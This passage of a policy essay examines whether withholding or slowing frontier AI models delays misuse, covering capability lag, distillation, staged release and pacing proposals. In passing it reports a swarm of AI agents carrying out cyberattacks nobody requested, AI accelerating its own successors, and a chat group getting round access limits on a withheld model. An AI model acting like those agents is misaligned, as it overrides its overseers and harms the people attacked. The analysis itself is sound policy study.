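It is less clear whether any of the paused research moved elsewhere. The funding pause could affect foreign laboratories that relied on American money, including the one in Rotterdam, but it didn't bind scientists funded by other governments. The definition of what it covered was also disputed. The National Institutes of Health let an American grantee continue supporting coronavirus research in Wuhan because it judged that the work fell outside the pause, which critics still dispute. Nobody seems to have counted such experiments worldwide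 before and after the pause, so there is no measure of how much research moved.

These pauses applied to researchers who meant no harm, so they are better evidence about whether leading AI developers could agree to wait than about whether criminals would find a substitute. The comparison with AI developers is still imperfect, because the influenza laboratories had far less money at stake.

### When restraint worked

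Restraint works better when there are few suppliers. Many small booters resell attacks from larger ones, and Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers received 97% of the automated orders sent to the seized sites. Despite this concentration, plenty of supply remained because the two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves of seizures. Only a few developers make the strongest closed AI models, but many sources offer good open-weight ones.

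For restraint to reduce misuse, the substitute also has to be expensive or inconvenient. A new web address costs a few dollars and Sliver is free, but an influenza researcher who loses a grant may need years to find another funder and a suitable laboratory. Training a frontier model is expensive, but an attacker who can download someone else's model doesn't have to pay to train one.

Pressure usually has to continue to stay effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and seems to have stopped the growth in attacks on British targets while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Repeated seizures also give criminals practice. After the first seizures, booters, which sell denial-of-service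 attacks, typically needed eight hours to get a newly registered address working. After the second, booters that police had already seized once needed about one hour.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about Vu and colleagues' study, argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be a win. By that standard, restraint can succeed even if it doesn't stop the most determined people.

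Someone must also be able to detect the misuse. Police can tell when a booter returns because it has to advertise, and Spamhaus can find control servers because they communicate over the internet. Biopreparat had no customers to attract and could hide its weapons work behind ordinary drug research. An AI model on a private computer is nearly as hard to observe as a closed laboratory.

Software is also harder to take back than most dangerous materials. Seizing enriched uranium reduces the supply, but a program remains available as long as anyone has a copy. In September 2016 Mirai's creator published the source code of the program, which had been used in a record-breaking denial-of-service attack, apparently for fear of arrest. Three weeks later an even larger Mirai attack disrupted Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike, spread among criminals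 after a copy leaked in 2022.

Pathogens fall in between because they reproduce, but only for someone with the skill and equipment to keep them alive. Open-weight models are much closer to Mirai, since anyone can copy the weights without limit.

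## How long does withholding a powerful model keep its abilities from malicious actors?

Withholding a powerful model usually keeps its abilities from malicious actors only for months. Open-weight models currently match the hacking ability of the best closed models after roughly four to seven months. A developer can withhold a model for longer, but by then an attacker can probably download a similar one.

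### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. This approach became known as staged release. A developer starts with weaker versions or a small group of users and watches for misuse before expanding the release.

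In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University published their own version of the full-size GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its full model for almost nine months, but anyone could get a similar one after six. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Staged release may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as many researchers had argued from the start.

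### Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar decision about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to let defenders use the model first, Anthropic withheld it because it believed the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. Anthropic also expected other developers to catch up before long.

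Anthropic first gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the partners, thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

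Before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. A progress report from May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 serious flaws across the partners' software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mozilla's improved techniques as well as more capable models, so the new model probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

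In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic withheld less than it thought. Epoch AI found Mythos less clearly ahead at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which partly supports him. But Mythos did have an advantage in exploitation. When CAISI tested models on building browser exploits, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8.

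A few people in a private online chat group got around the restriction on Anthropic's Mythos the day the model was announced, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They gained access partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they reportedly used the model for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

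David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the same article, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. No public evidence supports this, and Anthropic has since reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. But a developer shouldn't assume that an intelligence service can't get in if a chat group could.

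### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. To estimate it, AISI gave the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the same hacking tests as earlier closed models. For each open model, it then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

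The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's costs might differ.

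AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its tests to get the best out of them. It also warns that the results don't show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July, provided early evidence on this. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so.

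Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a combined score for hacking ability, and the organisation also tracks general ability. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task each model could complete, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

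| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
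| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research's study | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the tests cover different things. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking. The gap seems to depend on the model and the tasks chosen, so there is little reason to expect it to be the same for every ability. AISI warns against applying its figures to abilities other than hacking, so they can't be used to estimate the gap for biological weapons.

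Public tests can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. This could happen if developers train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai, for instance, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a programming test that CAISI created, the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Tests may also understate open models' abilities, because testers often run the models through outside companies, some of which may serve them badly.

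The lag between closed and open models is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows until the next one. Estimates of the lag would be longer if researchers counted from the day a developer finished a closed model rather than the day it was released.

For hacking, four to seven months is probably the best working estimate. It comes from several groups using different methods.

### What shortens the lag

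A developer can train a model directly for hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding flaws.

Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from about 3 hours to 10.5. Since open models are cheap to run, an attacker willing to pay for many tokens might get an open model to match a closed one sooner than tests with a fixed token limit suggest.

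The most disputed shortcut is distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission. It says that seven Chinese developers have run such campaigns against Claude since February 2026, and it gives the total number of exchanges for five of them. An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages below are rough because the periods are approximate.

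| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says the other two companies obtained records of other people's conversations with Claude, which SenseTime bought and MiniMax collected through a reselling service it secretly owned.

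Anthropic competes with these companies, and its report doesn't include their side. Anthropic also argues that the United States must keep its lead in AI, so it has a reason to present copying as important to China's progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused one of the companies, Moonshot, of distilling an Anthropic model.

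Even if all the accusations are true, the totals don't show how many months the copying saved. Z.ai, for example, used many of its exchanges only to clean up material it had already collected.

It is also unclear how much hacking ability distillation transfers. Anthropic says its research shows that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about them, because general reasoning helps with everything. But The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. Both could be right if distillation transfers some of the ability but not enough to match the original model.

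Another reason to withhold a model is to stop rivals from distilling it, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. But a rival can still learn from the next-best model, as Z.ai did after giving up on Fable. Its employees copied mostly from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's precautions on Fable could therefore delay Z.ai only while no comparable model was easier to copy.

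### Working out the delay

If a developer withholds a model for W months, and a rival releases an equally capable one without effective safeguards after L months, then:

Delay gained = the smaller of W and L

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for about nine months, but others had built a comparable model after about six, so OpenAI delayed misuse by six months at most. If a comparable model becomes available after five months, a developer that waits a year delays misuse no longer than one that waits five months, and the other seven months still inconvenience honest users.

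In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. This could delay malicious actors by at most two weeks, however far behind Z.ai's rivals were. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date.

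W is harder to pin down for Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, less than three months after calling such a model too disruptive for existing safeguards. W is about two months if Fable counts as a full release. But Fable's safeguards blocked security work, and Anthropic still reserves the less restricted versions for vetted users. For hacking, W had therefore reached eight months by early December and was still growing, so the delay depends on L.

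The delay depends on which rival model counts as comparable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it completed AISI's simulated attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits and had safeguards. If those safeguards had been poor, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview might have delayed many attackers by little more than two weeks.

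By the end of August, almost five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the open model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building browser exploits. Based on Epoch's estimate of the lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview more fully in October or November. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which now looks slightly too slow for the fastest of them.

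Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably kept its full hacking ability from most attackers for about five to seven months. The delay was shorter for anyone who could manage with a somewhat weaker model, and there was no delay for the chat group that gained access on the first day.

### Can defenders use the time?

A delay reduces harm only if somebody uses it to make attacks harder. With Mythos Preview, finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as rated. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, only 75 had a fix.

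Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about these data and criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic explains that it had sent most of the reports recently, that it probably missed some fixes, and that many maintainers were overwhelmed. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. This seems plausible, since a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and volunteers maintain much of this software. Publishing details of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, but Schneier is right that outsiders had to take the numbers on trust.

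Organisations that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security product, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This shows that defenders can do much of this work without the withheld model if they have staff to review the repairs.

A fix protects users only once they install it, and it can help attackers in the meantime. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a repair before Mozilla sends the update to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. An attacker could do this without a frontier model and without finding the flaw themselves. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months, but that doesn't hide the repaired code. Defenders who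 use the time a model is withheld to publish hundreds of fixes therefore also have to get them to users much faster than before.

### Is withholding already pointless?

Uren argued in June 2026 that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into better security than into guardrails and export bans.

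Uren's best evidence is that ordinary hacking doesn't require a frontier model. The unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used models from late 2025, and Uren thinks the hacker could now automate just as much with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. If so, withholding the next frontier model would not stop him.

Uren's case is weaker for harder attacks. He acknowledged that nobody could yet tell an open model to run a fully automated campaign, and that the open model he discussed was worse than closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws. The desktop version of Mythos 5 he envisions may also take longer to arrive than he implies. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within about a year, which leaves a long time to fix software.

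AISI accepts that open models will catch up, but treats the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed models. AISI and Uren agree that organisations should improve their security now, but disagree about whether a few months' delay is worth having. The value of a delay depends on the defender. Mozilla used the time to fix hundreds of flaws, but a company that takes a year to install updates would gain almost nothing from a six-month delay.

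AISI's view is more convincing for new abilities, as long as developers warn defenders about these abilities and help them prepare. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027.

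## Would it help if responsible developers slowed down or stopped?

If one developer slowed down alone, misuse would probably fall very little, because attackers could use its rivals' models. If all the leading developers slowed down together, attackers would probably get new abilities later, but defenders would have better models than attackers for less time. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how much trailing developers rely on the leading ones.

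Slowing down means taking longer to develop stronger models, which is different from withholding a finished one. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to repair their software while the public had no access, but if a developer delays building a model, nobody can use it in the meantime, including defenders.

### The argument against slowing

The usual argument has three steps:

1. Malicious actors will get powerful AI whatever careful developers do.
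2. Careful developers' models help people defend themselves.
3. So if careful developers pause, attackers keep improving and everyone else is left weaker.

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

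There is good evidence that malicious actors will get powerful AI eventually, since open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of closed ones within roughly four to seven months. A slowdown by the leading developers could still delay that if the developers of open models get part of their progress from them. But it can't take back models that people have already downloaded, and those are good enough for most of the attacks that Britain's NCSC has seen.

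The claim that careful developers' models help defenders is also well supported, at least for software. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But defenders would keep their existing models during a slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a slowdown in which a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. A hospital or software company could then use more AI than before, though not a newer model.

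Many defenders also haven't caught up with what existing models can do. Open-source maintainers, for example, had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and a stronger model would have found more for them to fix.

Whether everyone else ends up weaker when a careful developer pauses depends on who takes the lead. If a rival with equally good safeguards does, defenders can use its models and lose very little. Anthropic's worry is reasonable if the new leader publishes its models' weights without effective safeguards.

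The point about safety research is weaker for a short pause. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, so a developer could do a lot of useful research without training a stronger model. After a pause of several years, though, the developer would probably have lost customers, staff and influence.

### The argument for slowing

Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, though he thinks stopping altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call slowing "extremely necessary and urgent" in *Analysis of limiting pre-training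 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026).

Most of these people worry mainly about losing control of AI, not about misuse. Amodei says he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Slowing down might be a good response to both and still do little about criminals, so the claim that it would reduce misuse needs its own evidence.

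The case for slowing down starts with the claim that trailing AI developers depend on the leaders. They train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, read the leaders' published methods, and raise money from investors who have seen what the leaders achieved. ChatGPT's success, for example, led companies in the United States and China to rush out their own chatbots. If that claim is right, slowing the leaders would also slow progress in open-weight models, and criminals would have to wait longer for new abilities.

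Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often criticises AI companies, goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic's race for the lead makes others race too. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks this works less well than leading.

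People who favour slowing down also say it would give society time to prepare. Amodei thinks the first calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for research on keeping AI under control.

A delay would reduce misuse only if other people used the time, for instance to replace unsupported software or prepare hospitals for an outbreak. That work would still need funding, and an organisation that has ignored a known flaw for three years may well ignore it for three more months. But even a short delay could be valuable if AI abilities are about to become much more dangerous. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions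 of dollars in damage. He was thinking of agents that nobody controls, but a criminal with similar agents could presumably attempt the same.

### What a delay gains and costs

A simple model shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose leading developers would release a model with a new ability today, and followers would match it without effective safeguards L months later. The leaders instead take D months longer, and a share c of that delay passes on to the followers. The leaders then release their model in month D and the followers match it in month L + cD, so:

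- Misuse is delayed by cD months.
- The defenders' lead, the time when they have the ability and attackers don't, becomes L − (1 − c)D months.

If L = 6, D = 6 and c = 0.5, misuse of the new ability begins three months later, and the defenders' lead falls from six months to three. The table keeps L at six months and varies D and c.

| Share passed on (c) | Leaders delay 3 months | Leaders delay 6 months | Leaders delay 12 months |
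|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Misuse no later, lead of 3 months | Misuse no later, no lead | Misuse no later, followers 6 months ahead |
| 0.25 | Misuse 0.75 months later, lead of 3.75 | Misuse 1.5 months later, lead of 1.5 | Misuse 3 months later, followers 3 months ahead |
| 0.5 | Misuse 1.5 months later, lead of 4.5 | Misuse 3 months later, lead of 3 | Misuse 6 months later, no lead |
| 0.75 | Misuse 2.25 months later, lead of 5.25 | Misuse 4.5 months later, lead of 4.5 | Misuse 9 months later, lead of 3 |
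| 1 | Misuse 3 months later, lead of 6 | Misuse 6 months later, lead of 6 | Misuse 12 months later, lead of 6 |

People who oppose slowing in effect assume that c is close to 0, while those who favour it assume that c is fairly high. The results in which followers overtake the leaders are the least reliable, because a follower in the lead would have nobody to copy and would probably slow down.

Losing some of the lead may be acceptable if defenders can prepare without the new model. Suppose that one month of preparation with the new model is worth w months without it. The total preparation before attackers get the ability is then:

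- Without a delay: L × w
- With a delay: D + (L − (1 − c)D) × w

The delay leaves defenders better prepared when (1 − c) × w is less than 1. This requires w to be less than 2 when c = 0.5, and less than 4 when c = 0.75. When c = 0, a delay never helps if the new model is any use to defenders.

The value of w must vary widely between defenders. For Mozilla, which fixed far more Firefox flaws once it had Mythos Preview, w was probably well above 2, and a slowdown could have left Firefox less secure. A small hospital that needs to replace old computers gains almost nothing from a better model, so its w is close to 1 and it would benefit from almost any slowdown that also delayed attackers.

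Biological defence is probably more like the hospital. Stocks of protective equipment, disease surveillance and vaccine factories take years to build, and a new language model doesn't shorten that work much. If c were the same in both fields, slowing AI development would therefore do more good against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. But nobody has good estimates of L or c for biology.

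L is also fixed in the model, which may be wrong. AP (2026) reports an independent analysis by METR that found Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. If leading developers are speeding up by using models that nobody else has, their lead might grow if they don't slow down. A slowdown would then hurt defenders more than the table indicates.

### How much do followers depend on leaders?

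Nobody seems to have measured c, but several pieces of evidence bear on it.

The amount of illicit distillation suggests that followers get something valuable from leaders, since companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble for answers that didn't help them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*. Its later accusations, against five developers, cover roughly 190 million exchanges in total.

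The leaders also behave as if their methods would help others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This suggests that a follower who learned the leaders' methods would move faster. But it also shows that leaders already keep many of those methods secret, so followers have less to lose if the leaders slow down.

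The best evidence for a low c is what happened after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The company saw no attempts to distil the model, yet less than five months after the announcement, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building browser exploits. Z.ai evidently didn't need to copy Mythos Preview, but it could still copy other American models, whose developers hadn't slowed down. So this is good evidence that one company's restraint does little to slow others, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the leaders held back.

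Computing power matters too. Chhabra (2025), who testified to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If he is right, Chinese developers could use whatever chips they had to catch up during a pause, and c would be low. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, as he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Algorithms spread more easily than chips because people publish them or take them to a new employer, which makes a higher c more plausible.

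The length of the slowdown probably matters as well. When it begins, followers still have months of published research and released models to learn from, and only after using those up would they have to make more discoveries themselves. A three-month pause might therefore barely delay them, while a two-year pause might delay them by a much larger share of its length. But a two-year pause also gives followers far more time to overtake, so a higher c wouldn't necessarily make it the better choice.

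For a slowdown by all the leading developers, c is probably somewhere between the extremes, but that is a guess.

### One developer, all the leaders, or all countries

When only one leading developer slows down, followers can keep learning from the other leaders, so c is close to 0. Defenders don't lose much either, because they can use the other leaders' models. Most of the loss falls on the developer that slowed. The exception is a company far ahead of everyone else, because if it slowed down, the frontier would slow too.

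One example is Anthropic's latest delay. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company was holding back its newest model for six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for a model this capable. It also limited how its own employees could use the model, and Amodei said the delay could continue if he was not satisfied by January.

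The delay keeps Anthropic from giving attackers a strong model with weak safeguards, but during those six weeks they can still try OpenAI's or Google's models or download an open one. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such decisions. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it has also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position. These decisions show that companies will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage, but not that either company acted because of the other.

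A slowdown by all the leaders would leave followers without newer models to copy, so c should be higher, but such a slowdown is much harder to arrange. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei notes that some forms of cooperation between companies may also be illegal without government support.

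If states agreed to slow their developers, including those who publish open-weight models, the agreement would delay followers as well as leaders. In a fully effective agreement c would be 1, so misuse would come D months later and defenders would keep their whole lead. This is why including China is attractive. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI carries risks on the scale Amodei describes, governance can't be limited to a group of democracies. But the result depends on whether countries comply. A state that kept training in secret could gain a lead while the others waited, much as the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a ban.

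### States and criminals

A slowdown by leading developers would probably affect criminals more than it would affect a state with its own AI industry. Criminals use what others release, so they would have to wait longer if the slowdown delayed better open-weight models or a way into better closed ones. They could still use current models, however, which may be good enough for breaking into badly protected organisations.

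China can train strong models itself and would gain from a slowdown that applied only to its rivals. If c were 0.2 for China, a six-month delay by American developers would delay Chinese abilities by only 1.2 months and shorten a six-month American lead to 1.2 months. This is why Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must stay ahead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

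Other states are somewhere in between. The Russian spies who relied on Claude, for example, presumably had nothing as good at home. Slower progress at the frontier would leave them with weaker tools for a while, though their training and staff would still make them dangerous.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a delay of a few weeks. With a lead of about six months, it is much less plausible for a delay of a year, unless c is high or China also slows down.

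### What developers have promised

Developers have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, has since April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

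On the marginal-risk reasoning, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but they still inconvenience honest users. However, a rival's model may be harder to obtain or less useful for a particular attack, so a model rated equally dangerous isn't necessarily a perfect substitute. OpenAI would also be deciding for itself whether to relax its safeguards, while under commercial pressure. If two companies had clauses like this, each could cite the other's decision as a reason to relax its safeguards a little further, although the requirement to stay more protective than the rival should limit this.

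Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change. The company's recent decisions have made its safeguards stricter. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model's hacking ability, the first that the company has rated Critical, requires stronger safeguards.

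Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could make sure the model was safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics saw this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of whether people can trust the company's commitments at all.

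The current version, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits itself to delay in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
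- If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that people who oppose slowing worry about most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that situation, but doesn't promise one. Both commitments also apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model that was excellent only at hacking wouldn't trigger them.

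Anthropic promises to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do. But it recommends more to the industry than it promises itself. It thinks that once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, developers will probably need security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more kinds of request and advise governments on how to detect such threats.

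### Choosing what to slow

Developers also disagree about how to define a slowdown they could all follow. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better.

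Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and discussing the idea's drawbacks. His stated aim is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, so he was not proposing a remedy for misuse. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of the drawbacks. Developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, then improve their models quickly once the limit rose. In the delay model, that would make the real D shorter than the announced one.

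The first problem is already visible in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game a limit on loss, though they still think it would be better than nothing.

Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pausing training and release until the developer has suitable safeguards, because such pauses reward companies for making their models safer. Amodei is also open to limits on the computing power used for AI research.

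How much a limit on AI development reduces misuse depends heavily on what the limit covers. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking through practice on cyber tasks, a kind of training that a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict. A developer could stay within such a limit and still release a model that is much better at hacking.

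## What reduces misuse when some developers do not hold back?

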